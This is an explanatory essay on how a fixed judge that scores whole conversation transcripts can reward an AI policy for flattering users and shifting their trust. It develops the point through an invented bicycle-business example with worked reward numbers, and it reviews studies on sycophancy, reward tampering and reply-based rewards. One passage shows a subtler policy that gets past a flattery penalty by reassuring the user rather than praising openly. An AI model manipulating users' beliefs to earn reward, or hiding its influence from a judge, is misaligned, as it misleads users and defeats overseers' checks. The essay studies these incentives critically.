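# How user replies in conversation transcripts make a fixed judge's reward depend on the user's state of mind

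## How a conversation is turned into a reward

Conversational AI models such as ChatGPT first learn to predict text, and are then trained to be useful to talk to, partly through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model acts, something assigns the result a number called the reward, and training makes actions with high rewards more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces the idea with a thermostat that at first switches a heater on and off at random. It gets one point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and after much trial and error it learns to heat the room when the room is cold.

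A policy is the rule that picks the next action. The thermostat's policy turns a temperature into "on" or "off". A conversational model's policy assigns a probability to each message the model might write next, given the conversation so far. Researchers usually call the model being trained "the policy".

The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually ends each episode after one response. A dataset supplies a prompt, the policy writes a response, and the response gets a score. The next prompt doesn't depend on that response, so the assistant never receives a reply. To train a model that performs well over a long conversation, developers have to include replies to the assistant, and those replies can then affect the score.

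### The training loop

The user sends an opening message and the policy writes a response. The user then sends a user reply, which may be a new question, a correction or a word of thanks. The part of the reply that shows approval or disapproval is the user reaction. After a few exchanges the conversation stops, and the judge scores the transcript, which is the written record of both sides. The training procedure runs several conversations from the same opening message, compares their scores, and makes the policy's messages in the better-scoring ones more probable. The user's messages serve only as context. In *MIMESIS* (2026), for instance, the policy conditions on everything the user has written, but training adjusts the probability of only the words the policy produced.

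A conversation is a sequence u₁, a₁, u₂, a₂, …, where each u is a user message and each a is an assistant message. Its probability is the product of the policy's probability of each a and the user's probability of each u, each given everything before it. Training changes the policy's probabilities to raise the average score and leaves the user's way of responding as it is. The user's messages still change, because the user is answering different assistant messages.

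People are slow and expensive conversation partners, so developers often use a user simulator, a model that plays the user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, ran the loop with simulated conversations of up to five exchanges. Each training step used 320 conversations, five from each opening, and a full run took about 300 steps, or roughly 100,000 conversations. They varied only the simulator. When 283 people compared the results, an assistant trained against a simulator built from real chat logs beat the untrained assistant 58% of the time. One trained against a general model instructed to act like a user won 51% of the time, which is no detectable improvement. So the user's half of the conversation considerably affects what the policy learns, even though training updates only the policy.

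### A conversation about a business plan

Suppose a user wants to leave a salaried job to start a mobile bicycle-repair business, and asks an assistant what it thinks of the plan. The plan's forecast assumes twelve repairs a day from the first month.

In one version the assistant is candid. It says straight away that one mechanic who also has to drive between customers will more likely manage six, and that the business loses money at six. The user's last reply is "Hm. I'm less sure about this than I was. I'll have to go back over the numbers."

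In the other version, the assistant opens by calling the plan excellent and saying the user is obviously ready, though nothing in the plan supports either claim. Near the end, it mentions the twelve repairs as a figure to watch. The user's last reply is "Thank you so much! This is exactly what I needed."

The plan is equally shaky in both versions, but the assistant's wording and the user state (the user's beliefs, mood, trust and preferences at a given moment) differ. After the candid answer, the user feels deflated and believes the plan is risky, while after the confident one, the user believes the plan is sound and trusts the assistant that praised it. An outsider cannot observe the user state directly and has to infer it from what the user types.

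### Three sources of the score

The most obvious source of a reward is a participant rating, a score from the user who took part in the conversation, such as a thumbs-up or a number of stars. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) uses about 2,100 conversations whose participants had rated their own satisfaction on a five-point scale. Participants know things the transcript doesn't show, including what they really wanted, how much a delay annoyed them and whether an explanation convinced them. But they may well not know whether the advice was right. The would-be bicycle mechanic asked for an opinion because the answer wasn't obvious, and has little reason to doubt the forecast after reading the confident version.

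A second option is to give the whole transcript to a fixed judge, meaning a model or person outside the conversation who scores transcripts by a standard that the conversation cannot change. The judge may be a general language model with written scoring instructions. It may also be a reward model, which learns to predict a score for a response, typically from many human choices between pairs of responses, and is then used to train another model. The conversation does not change the weights or instructions of either kind of model. A score that depends on the transcript alone is a transcript-based reward. Suh and colleagues had two language models each score the full conversation with a whole number from 0 to 10, and used the average as the reward. The judges also saw a short statement of what the user wanted to achieve, which the policy did not see.

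This judge has every user reply but not what the user left unsaid, which can be a lot. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* that a user who finds an answer incomplete will often just rephrase the request without mentioning the failure. In *Online vs Offline*, Svikhnushina and Pu (2024) studied conversations with chatbots meant to show empathy. Participants had already rated these conversations, and outsiders then rated the transcripts. The rank correlation between the outsiders' and participants' ratings was only 0.32. For GPT-4 with detailed instructions, it was 0.58. In Gooding and Grefenstette's data, a language model that read full transcripts picked the conversation with the higher participant rating in 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

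The remaining option is a fixed judge that sees the conversation only up to the response it is scoring. To score the response aₜ, this judge gets u₁, a₁ and so on up to uₜ and aₜ, but not the user's next message uₜ₊₁. Naous and colleagues used a judge of this sort in some of their training runs. In the business plan example, it would read the forecast and the assistant's opinion, but not the reply that shows whether the user ended up doubtful or delighted. In a longer conversation, it would still read the user's replies to earlier messages, because they are part of the history.

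A judge that doesn't see the user's next message can miss evidence that a response failed. In one of Naous and colleagues' example conversations, a user is trying to build a browser extension and the assistant supplies a file. The user replies with an error message showing that the file is not valid JSON, the format the browser expects. Without that reply, the judge would have to find the bad syntax itself. Effects that build up over several exchanges are even harder to catch from a single response, and *SimulatorArena* (2025) names this as a weakness of older tests that scored single responses to a ready-made history. Developers therefore have a good reason to show the judge the whole conversation.

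### Why developers use fixed judges

Cost is a major reason to use a language model as the judge instead of people. Lambert estimates that one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars, while one from a language model costs less than a cent. At those rates, labelling each of the 100,000 conversations in a run like that of Suh and colleagues would cost at least 100,000 dollars with people and under 1,000 with a model. Speed also matters, because the policy cannot improve until the scores arrive, and a model returns them in seconds at any hour. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025) takes its reward entirely from a language-model judge and says this lets the method scale without human labels.

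The saving is less clear when the user is a simulator. Naous and colleagues trained simulators to rate each response from the user's point of view before replying, in effect giving a simulated participant rating. Training on those ratings took less than half the computation of training with a separate judge, and the assistants met about the same share of the requirements on a checklist test (41.4% against 41.1%). If computation were the only consideration, a developer with a good simulator might do without the judge.

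A language model with fixed instructions and the randomness turned down is also attractive as a judge because it gives nearly the same number each time it reads the same transcript. Human raters disagree with one another, and some are stricter than others. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 written conversations about films, with about five ratings for each. They estimated reliability on a scale where 1 would mean that ratings differ only because the conversations do. The reliability of a single rating was 0.30 for satisfaction and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging the ratings for each conversation raised these to 0.69 and 0.41.

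A fixed judge's repeatability is useful, but the judge may give the same wrong score each time, so its scores still need checking against something else. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but not very biased, while labels from models have little noise and more bias. Suh and colleagues tested their assistants with a different set of judges from the ones that had supplied the reward, because a policy can learn the quirks of its own judge.

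The most important reason here is independence. A participant's rating comes from someone the assistant has just had a chance to influence. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people rated the responses of a sycophantic model, one inclined to take the user's side, about 9% higher in quality than those of a non-sycophantic model. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

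The user studies in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) are closer to the bicycle business example. Participants discussed everyday tasks with an AI that was objective, ordinary, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic. They were least satisfied with the objective AI, rating it 3.76 on average against 4.41 for the ordinary one, and they also trusted it less. Its users had about five times the odds of leaving less confident than before, although the evidence for a difference in lost confidence across all four versions was borderline after statistical correction (p = 0.056). The sycophantic versions did not score significantly above the ordinary one.

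Companies do train on ratings of this kind. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks among the signals it uses to shape its models, and admits that it relied too heavily on short-term feedback in one update. The worry also applies to paid labelling. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also choose between the responses, since a different person might be harder to flatter.

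If a fixed judge scores the whole transcript, its reward can depend on the user's state of mind, because the transcript includes the user's replies. Suppose a user is deciding whether to put their savings into a bicycle business. If the assistant tells them they are obviously ready, the conversation may end in warm thanks, while a more cautious answer may leave them in doubt. A judge that looks for signs of a helpful answer could easily count the thanks as one. The assistant would then have affected its reward by changing the user's mind, even though the judge stayed the same.

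Real users seldom write a line as clear as the one in the invented example. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, used a language model to sort the user messages in a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations. Only 1.25% of the messages expressed praise, while 26.5% asked for another attempt and gave some indication of what was wrong. In practice, the absence of a complaint may therefore matter more than a thank-you.

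Whether any of this shapes the policy depends on what raises its reward. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) informally describes a system as having an incentive towards a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward in training. When does a fixed judge who reads user replies give a policy an incentive to change the user's beliefs and feelings beyond what a better answer would do? Can the judge discount those replies without losing the information they contain about the answer?

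## Why a fixed judge can still reward changing the user's mind

### From a message to a score

In the bicycle-repair conversation, the assistant's message changes the user state, the user state shapes the reply, and the judge scores a transcript that includes the reply. With z for the user state and r for the score, the chain is

aₜ → zₜ₊₁ → uₜ₊₁ → r

The score is r = J(u₁, a₁, …, aₜ, uₜ₊₁), where J is the judge's fixed function from transcripts to numbers. The user's state of mind, z, is not an input to J, but it affects the user's messages u, which are. Changing z can therefore change the score, even though the judge may have no criterion for what z should be.

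The message also affects the score in more direct ways. The judge reads the message aₜ and can mark it down for bad arithmetic. Some replies depend on the message but hardly on the user's mood, such as when the user pastes in an error from the assistant's code.

Naous and colleagues built the user state into their simulators. Before each user message, the simulator generates a private thought, a rating, a reaction and a few other items, which together serve as z. The probability of the next message is then P(z | c) · P(u | z, c), where c is the conversation so far. This step made a simulator with four billion parameters somewhat better at predicting real users' messages, lowering its perplexity from 4.05 to 3.65. Perplexity is lower when a model assigns the real text a higher probability. The step didn't make the simulator better at producing complaints where real users complained. Its F1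 score was 69 with the step and 72 without, where 100 would mean no missed complaints and no false alarms. Another language model also guessed the states used in training, so these results are only indirect evidence about what goes on in users' minds.

### Two policies and one judge

Some invented numbers show how much the user's state can matter. Suppose the score is (1 − w) times the quality of the advice plus w times the chance that the user says thanks, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. The reply weight, w, is how much the score rises if the user's reply changes from no thanks to thanks while the assistant's messages stay the same. A user who trusts the assistant's verdict says thanks with probability 0.9, and a doubtful user does so with probability 0.3.

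A candid policy gives advice of quality 0.80 and leaves 20% of users trusting it. Users who trust the policy thank it with probability 0.9, and the rest with probability 0.3, so the overall chance of thanks is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. An overconfident policy gives advice of quality 0.74 but leaves 80% of users trusting it, so its chance of thanks is 0.78.

| Reply weight w | Candid policy | Overconfident policy |
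|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.740 |
| 0.1 | 0.762 | 0.744 |
| 1/7 | 0.746 | 0.746 |
| 0.3 | 0.686 | 0.752 |

The overconfident policy scores 0.06 lower on quality and 0.36 higher on thanks. It therefore gets the higher reward when 0.36w is greater than 0.06(1 − w), which happens when w is above 1/7, or about 0.14. At w = 0.3, the judge still gives more than twice as much weight to the advice as to the thanks, but the policy with the worse advice gets the higher reward.

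The value 1/7 is not a safe limit, because it depends on these two policies, and training can find others in between. At w = 0.1, leaving an extra ten percentage points of users trusting raises the score by 0.006, enough to offset a quality loss of up to 0.0067. At w = 0.3, the same shift offsets a loss of up to 0.026. A small reply weight therefore keeps large distortions from raising the score, but small ones can still raise it.

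The formula also doesn't always favour overconfidence. A policy that kept the candid advice, with its score of 0.80, and explained it well enough that 80% of users trusted it would score 0.794 at w = 0.3, higher than either of the other policies. Overconfidence has the advantage only if it is an easier way to get users to say thanks.

Real users seldom give thanks, as the ChatGPT logs showed. Suppose trusting users gave thanks 2% of the time and doubtful ones 0.5%. The overconfident policy would then raise the chance of thanks by less than one percentage point, and would win only if w were above 0.87. Complaints are more common. Naous and colleagues used a language model to label nearly 239,000 user turns from such logs, and it found criticism in 14.15% of them. If trusting users complain 5% of the time and doubtful ones 25%, the overconfident policy cuts complaints from 21% to 9%. If the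 judge rewards the absence of complaints instead of thanks, that policy wins once w passes 1/3.

### What counts as an incentive

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives an exact definition of an "instrumental control incentive" using causal influence diagrams. A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. One node stands for the agent's decision, at least one stands for the utility the agent maximises, and the others stand for further features of the situation. Arrows run from causes to effects. The definition uses a thought experiment in which the agent can choose how its decision affects a feature X separately from how the decision affects everything else. If that choice would make a difference to the utility, the agent has an incentive to control X.

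The condition is E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U] for every optimal policy, where both expectations are conditioned on what the agent knows when it decides. U is the utility, and U_{X_d} is the utility the agent would get if X took the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else followed from the agent's actual decision. If the decision is the assistant's message, X is the user state, and U is the judge's score, then the condition describes an incentive to control the user state, because the policy can raise its expected reward by changing it.

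At w = 0.3, the thought experiment has the judge read the overconfident answer but leaves the user in the state that the candid answer would have produced. The quality is still 0.74, but only 20% of users are trusting, so the chance of thanks is 0.42 and the score is 0.644. The overconfident policy's real score was 0.752, so its effect on the user's state adds 0.108. Its worse advice lowers its score by 0.042 relative to the candid policy, which leaves it ahead by 0.066.

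The incentive to control the user state exists even when the candid policy scores higher. At w = 0.1 the candid policy scores 0.762, but it would score 0.798 if it left as many users trusting as the other policy does. Control over the user state can therefore raise the reward at any positive reply weight. The diagram can't show whether that gain would outweigh the loss from the advice the policy would have to sacrifice. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't compare the strengths of different incentives.

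They also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on X exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the utility. In their example, a system chooses posts to get clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system may gain by changing the opinions. For instance, it might show posts that stir up strong emotions because an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. In a conversation, the path runs from the message through the user's state and the reply to the score.

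A path makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) points out that a diagram can rule out such an incentive but can never prove that it exists, since a variable may not respond to everything the diagram shows as its cause. For example, a judge may read a user's thanks and give them no weight.

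### A changing reward function, or a fixed one with a changing input

The problem is more obvious when users do the scoring themselves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* using what they call a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function. Their version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers any beliefs, preferences or emotions that affect how the person evaluates what the AI does. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the AI's actions can change θ.

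In one example, Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. He gives the system 10 points per step if it leaves him alone. The first time it shows him conspiracy theories, he gives it −100 points and becomes a believer, and after that he gives it 100 points each time it shows him more. Converting Bob earns a total of 0 points over two steps and 100 over three, while leaving him alone earns 20 and 30. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will therefore convert him if it has three or more steps. If Bob instead rates every step at the end, from his final point of view, one step is enough.

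A participant rating has this form, because users rate by their own standard, which the conversation may have changed. A fixed judge replaces the whole family of R_θ with a single function J. If an outsider who objected to the conspiracy theories had scored every step of Bob's case, and ignored anything Bob said about them, converting him would have earned no reward.

But the transcript includes what the user says. Take the overconfident answer at w = 0.3 and average over the possible replies. A trusting user brings it 0.7 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.788, and a doubtful user brings it 0.608. J is the same in both cases, and so is the assistant's message. In general, the average is

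R̄(z) = Σᵤ P(u | z, c, a) · J(c, a, u)

where c is the conversation before the message a. The bar on R̄ marks an average over replies. Since training raises average scores, the policy learns from something that varies with z, much as Bob's ratings vary with θ.

Carroll and colleagues note that one could make a changing reward function look fixed by counting θ as part of the state and writing a single function of the enlarged state. The rewards would be the same, and so would the gain from changing Bob. They also prove that if the state includes the full history, an ordinary fixed reward can express any way a designer chooses to value whole sequences of events. So knowing that a reward function is fixed isn't very informative without also knowing what its inputs are and whether the policy can affect them.

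A participant's state of mind can affect their own rating in many ways, but it can affect a fixed judge's rating only through the text. If a delighted user and a resentful one both type "OK, next question", the judge can't reward the delight. A judge can also discount what a user says, which a participant can't easily do with their own enthusiasm. Carroll and colleagues mention outside evaluators only briefly and leave the details to future work. They note that the direct incentive is then to influence the evaluator, though this may also create an incentive to influence the person in the conversation.

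Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes how the reward is computed, and with the input if it distorts the information used to compute it. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. A fixed judge rules out tampering with the function, but the user's thanks work rather like the GPS reading, because the judge treats them as a sign that the advice was good. Unlike the broken receiver, the user may be reporting their feelings accurately. The overconfident answer instead makes those feelings a less reliable sign of good advice.

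### Four conditions

In the example, the gain that a policy makes by way of the user state is a product of four factors:

gain = w × (p₁ − p₀) × (m₁ − m₀) × k

1. w is the judge's reply weight.
2. p₁ − p₀ is the difference between a trusting user's chance of giving thanks and a doubtful user's.
3. m₁ − m₀ is the difference between the shares of users that the two policies leave trusting.
4. k is the fraction of the resulting change in score that training credits to the message that caused it.

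The gain with the numbers above and full credit is 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.108, as before. If any factor is zero, the gain is zero. The incentive therefore exists only if the judge's reply weight is positive, replies depend on the user's state, the policy can change that state, and training gives earlier messages credit for later replies.

A developer can't bring the reply weight to zero just by leaving the user's feelings out of the scoring instructions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) discusses "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, where the right reward is hard to specify and deliberate interference can easily do harm. A reward function with no term for a delicate state may still give an agent an incentive to control it, because that state affects other things the reward measures. For example, "Score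 how helpful the assistant was" doesn't mention trust, but if the judge treats thanks as evidence of help, a more trusting user still means a higher score. A judge that marked transcripts down whenever the user sounded pleased would overcorrect. Its reply weight would be negative, and it would reward the policy for leaving users less pleased than they should be.

Replies don't depend on the user's state if users write the same thing however they feel. This must happen fairly often, since about 85% of the labelled turns in the data of Naous and colleagues contained neither praise nor criticism. But a neutral reply can still reveal the user's state. For example, a user who asks "Which van should I buy?" has accepted the plan, even without saying thanks.

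In training with simulated users, this condition depends on the simulator. If the simulator works through a prepared list of questions regardless of the answers, the policy gains nothing by improving the simulated user's mood. If it gives thanks more readily than people do, the incentive may be stronger in training than with real users. Simulators differ measurably in how they react. A four-billion-parameter model that Naous and colleagues only instructed to act like a user scored 57 on the F1 measure of well-timed complaints, while a model of the same size trained on real users' messages scored 72.

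The policy can't change the user's state of mind if the user never reads what it writes. This is the case when a developer gives the policy an existing conversation and scores one new response. Any thanks from the user in that conversation were for another assistant's messages.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) shows why this matters even when the standard is simply the truth. Its example is a question-answering system that earns a reward if its answer turns out to be correct. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence, which may make the prediction come true. The paper analyses a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a coin toss decides what happens to each answer. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is zero. On tails, nobody reads it, and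 a machine later sets the reward by comparing the answer with the facts. The system can therefore affect the company only when doing so can't increase its reward. This method can't be used in quite the same way in conversations, because a user can't reply to a message they haven't read.

A common arrangement gives every message in a conversation the score of the whole transcript, so k = 1. Scoring each message before the user replies, and crediting it with nothing else, makes k = 0. Hiding the user's next message from the judge isn't enough to make k = 0 if later scores still count towards a message's reward. Naous and colleagues used a judge that didn't see the user's next message, but the policy's reward was the average of the judge's scores over the conversation. When the judge scored the second response, it could see how the user had reacted to the first. If a grateful reaction raised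 the second response's score, the average would also reward the first message for it. This could happen with every message except the last, which had no later score to affect.

Even when all four conditions hold, the influence may be welcome. A maths tutor changes what students believe, and a student who has understood will write better replies. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and doesn't want her AI personal trainer to bother her. Once it has nudged her into exercising, she is glad and wants more nudges. The rewards and the effects of each action are exactly the same as in Bob's case. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to the conspiracy theories, so their judgement must depend on something the mathematics leaves out.

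### If the score covers only the next reply

A developer might limit the credit instead of removing it, by scoring each message on the user's next reply and nothing later. The assistant would then have no reason to pursue schemes that raise its reward only several messages later, such as spending three messages building rapport so that the user accepts its verdict in the fourth. Carroll and colleagues note that a system can't learn influence that takes longer than the period over which training adds up its rewards. Converting Bob, too, is worthwhile only if the system counts rewards over at least three steps.

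Praise works much faster than that. If the assistant calls the business plan excellent and the user thanks it in the next message, the whole gain of 0.108 remains.

Giving credit over a shorter period can even make matters worse. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, a recommender system can show a user clickbait or proper news. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but the user becomes disillusioned and later engages less. A system that looks one step ahead chooses clickbait every time, while one that looks further ahead chooses news. Carroll and colleagues report that this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring systems that look further ahead. Similarly, suppose the would-be mechanic checks the numbers, finds the mistake and complains two messages later. A score that covers the whole conversation includes the complaint, but one that covers only the next reply doesn't.

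Lengthening the period isn't a general solution either. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases with two possible user states, where the AI can move the user into the second state and nothing can undo the change. They prove that if the average reward per step after the change is higher than the best the AI could get without it, then over a long enough period the best policy always makes the change. Conversations are also short compared with the consequences of the advice. A business that manages six repairs a day instead of twelve may take months to fail, long after the transcript ends.

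It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system effectively looks. Some recommender systems pick one item at a time, based on its predicted effect on the length of the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers keep retraining the predictor on data from the latest version of the system, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one that plans for the whole session. The same could happen with a judge that scores a single response by predicting how satisfied the user will eventually be. The judge wouldn't need to see any later replies, because its prediction would already take them into account.

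### The case for a fixed judge

A fixed judge is still harder to exploit than a participant, who rates the assistant after it has had a chance to win them over. A persuasive passage might mislead the judge, but the judge doesn't become more trusting from one conversation to the next.

The judge also sees the assistant's half of the conversation. In their work on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a deterministic policy reliably does the task, then some reward function that sees the full history of actions and observations avoids input tampering. Such a function can check everything the agent has done and give reward only as long as the agent has followed the good policy. They acknowledge that this helps little in practice, since anyone who could write that function could more easily program the good policy directly. Developers need a judge that can recognise good work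 it hasn't seen before. Still, the result means that reading a whole transcript, user replies included, doesn't in itself make a judge exploitable; that depends on how the judge interprets the replies.

Flattery is often easy to see, as in the overconfident answer, so suppose the judge subtracts a penalty when it detects it. At w = 0.3, the overconfident policy leads by 0.066, so any larger penalty makes the candid policy score higher. For other reply weights, the penalty must exceed 0.42w − 0.06, which is 0.15 at w = 0.5. If the judge detects the flattery in only one conversation out of three, the penalty at w = 0.3 has to be about 0.2 each time.

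If the penalty is smaller than the gain from the user's reactions, the overconfident policy still scores higher than the candid one. Even a large enough penalty applies only to what the judge can identify. Suppose a third policy never says "excellent", but discusses the plan's strengths at length and mentions the twelve repairs briefly, near the end, in accurate but reassuring terms. Suppose also that its advice has quality 0.77 and that it leaves 65% of users trusting. Its chance of thanks is then 0.69, and at w = 0.3 it scores 0.746. With a penalty of 0.10 for open flattery, the overconfident policy drops to 0.652, below the candid policy's 0.686, but the third policy still scores higher than both. The penalty would have raised the quality of the advice from 0.74 to 0.77, but it would also have moved the policy towards influence that is harder to spot.

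A judge that knew how many repairs one mechanic can manage in a day would also catch this and give the advice a lower mark for quality. The better a judge can assess the advice directly, the less it needs the user's thanks as evidence, and the lower its reply weight can be. But the judge is most likely to rely on the user's reaction when the advice is hard to assess, which is also when the judge is least able to recognise misplaced confidence.

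A fixed standard can have another problem, which doesn't involve replies. Carroll and colleagues consider a system that judges everything by the user's original preferences and ignores any later change in them. Their example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would be unhappy as one. Although the standard stays fixed, the system gets its highest score by turning him into a poet, after which he dislikes his life.

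### An incentive is not yet a behaviour

All of this concerns which policies would score highest, and a trained model may not be one of them. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives from intention. An instrumental control incentive exists if optimal policies would gain or lose from controlling some variable, while intention concerns why an agent chose its policy. The same diagrams help to analyse both, but showing that a reward favours trusting users doesn't show that a particular model is trying to make its users trusting.

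A model may fail to learn a behaviour that would earn more reward. Training can only make a message more probable if the policy sometimes writes it, so a model that never produces the overconfident answer will never receive the extra reward for it. Chance also affects the reward, since a doubtful user sometimes says thanks and a trusting one sometimes doesn't, but this is probably only a small obstacle. The experiments by Suh and colleagues have 320 conversations in a training step. If half of them followed each policy and the thanks were the only source of noise, the lead of 0.066 would be about four times its standard error, so one step would usually be enough to show which policy scores better.

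A model can learn to change the user's mind without understanding that it is doing so. Everitt and colleagues expect such incentives to matter mainly for capable systems, but they leave open whether a system needs advanced causal reasoning to act on them, and they quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that competence often comes before comprehension. Training makes higher-scoring openings more probable. If users tend to reply with thanks after "What an excellent plan", and thanks raise the score, that opening can become more common even if nothing in the model represents the user's trust.

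However, a model may praise a business plan only because it learned from a lot of polite human writing. It would then do so even if the judge didn't reward thanks from the user. A transcript full of flattery doesn't show whether the cause is the reward or the human writing. To find out, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with different rewards and see whether the flattery changes.

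## How judges and reward models use what users say back

The reply weight of 0.3 in the bicycle example was invented. In a real system, nobody sets the weight directly. It results from the judge's instructions, what the judge gets to read, or the data used to train a reward model. For example, a developer can tell the judge to go by how the user behaved, show it a response with the user's next message and ask whether the response worked, or train a reward model on old replies.

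### A rubric about the user's behaviour

Alibaba's Qwen business unit wanted a satisfaction score for every conversation with its assistant, to monitor quality and compare versions of the product. Explicit ratings were too rare, and conversation length is ambiguous because people may stay when they are absorbed or confused. In *BoRP*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the scorer they built instead.

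BoRP uses a written rubric to score each session from 1 to 5. To create the rubric, Sun and colleagues first used a language model's internal states to find sessions that looked extreme. A larger model compared the best and worst of these and drafted the criteria. Human experts then scored 700 sessions with the finished rubric. To score a new session, BoRP runs it through a language model twice, once with the score "5" at the end and once with "1", and takes the difference between the model's internal states. A regression fitted to the experts' scores converts that difference into a score. Because the model doesn't have to generate text, one graphics processor can score 57,800 sessions an hour.

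The rubric in the main experiments measures "user acceptance". In shortened form, it is:

| Score | What the user does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Praises the answer or thanks the assistant warmly |
| 4 | Builds on the answer, goes on to a similar task, or approves in the end after some corrections |
| 3 | Shows no opinion of the answer, or jumps to another topic |
| 2 | Points out errors, repeats a question, or ends on a complaint after a promising start |
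| 1 | Insults the assistant or calls the answer useless |

Every level describes the user, and none refers to whether the answer was right. But the scoring prompt instructs the model to score only the assistant's final response, so in effect the model has to score that response by how the user behaved.

If the user's behaviour fits several levels, the score depends on how the conversation ends. Under the prompt's "Outcome-Oriented Principle", a good ending means a high score and a bad ending a low one. The assistant therefore gets a 4 if the user complains and later approves, but a 2 if the user approves and later complains.

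In the bicycle example, the thanks that follow the overconfident answer would clearly get a 5, since the rubric lists "Thank you very much" as a sign of that score. The reply to the candid answer expresses doubt about the plan but no view of the answer, so it would probably get a 3. On a scale from 0 to 1, the two scores would differ by 0.5.

This is reasonable for a measure of satisfaction, because what users say is good evidence of whether they are satisfied. BoRP also matches the experts' scores well. It reached 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-Max, which wrote out its scores in the usual way, reached 0.73. The experts' agreement with each other was above 0.90, probably in part because it is easier to agree on what a user did than on how good some advice was. BoRP's score measures how closely it reproduces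 the experts' reading of the user, not how well it recognises good advice.

Sun and colleagues say that BoRP is for monitoring and A/B tests, and that it can't simply replace the reward models used in reinforcement learning. In an A/B test, a company gives different users different versions of a product and compares the results. This involves no training, but the company can still select for whatever the score measures. If it kept launching the version with the higher score, the assistant would gradually become one that leaves users saying thanks. This would be much slower than reinforcement learning, because it selects among a few versions rather than among hundreds of conversations per step.

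### The next message as evidence

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that carries out tasks on the user's computer. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains the model behind the assistant while people use it.

After the assistant responds to a request, the system waits for the user's next message and sends both to a judge, which votes +1 if the response succeeded, −1 if it failed and 0 if the evidence is unclear. The system can collect several votes on the same pair and use the majority as the reward. The model learns nothing from a reward of 0 in this part of the training. A live user sees only one response to each request, so the system has no alternatives to compare it with, and the reward alone determines whether the response becomes more or less probable. In the experiments with personal assistants, the system updated the model after every 16 samples.

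The judge's instructions tell it to treat a response as good if the user moves on or says thanks, and as bad if the user asks for another attempt, corrects something or rephrases the request. They emphasize that the judge must treat requests for changes as negative feedback, not as new tasks.

The judge is given only the response and the message after it, without the user's original request or the rest of the conversation. It has to infer from these two texts what the user wanted and whether the response did it. It may detect an arithmetic error, but it can't detect that the assistant answered the wrong question unless the user complains. With so little other evidence, the judge can hardly avoid giving the user's reply a lot of weight. If the reply changed from "thanks" to "no, do it again", the reward for the same response could go from +1 to −1, which is the whole range.

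The candid assistant might say that one mechanic will manage about six repairs a day, and the user might reply, "That can't be right. Check it again." Under its instructions, the judge should then vote −1, even though the answer was accurate. If the overconfident assistant praises the plan and the user asks "Which van should I buy?", the judge should vote +1 because the user has moved on. The rule about moving on probably matters much more than the one about thanks, because real users rarely say thank you.

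Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to replies that don't come from people. When an assistant runs a command, the next message may be the computer's output, and an error then counts against the command. This use of the method is much safer because a program's output can be misleading, but it doesn't depend on how confident the assistant sounded. The judge's instructions explain the difference between a user and a tool, but they don't mention that a user might be satisfied with a bad answer.

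Wang and colleagues tested the personal assistant with three simulated users: a student who disliked answers that looked AI-written, with bold text and numbered lists, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments for pupils. They counted the sessions it took before the assistant's first response met a user's preference three times running. When all three users trained one model together, this took an average of 14.1 sessions with the votes alone and 10.3 when hints extracted from the users' corrections were added. A reward based on replies can therefore change a model's habits within 10 to 15 sessions.

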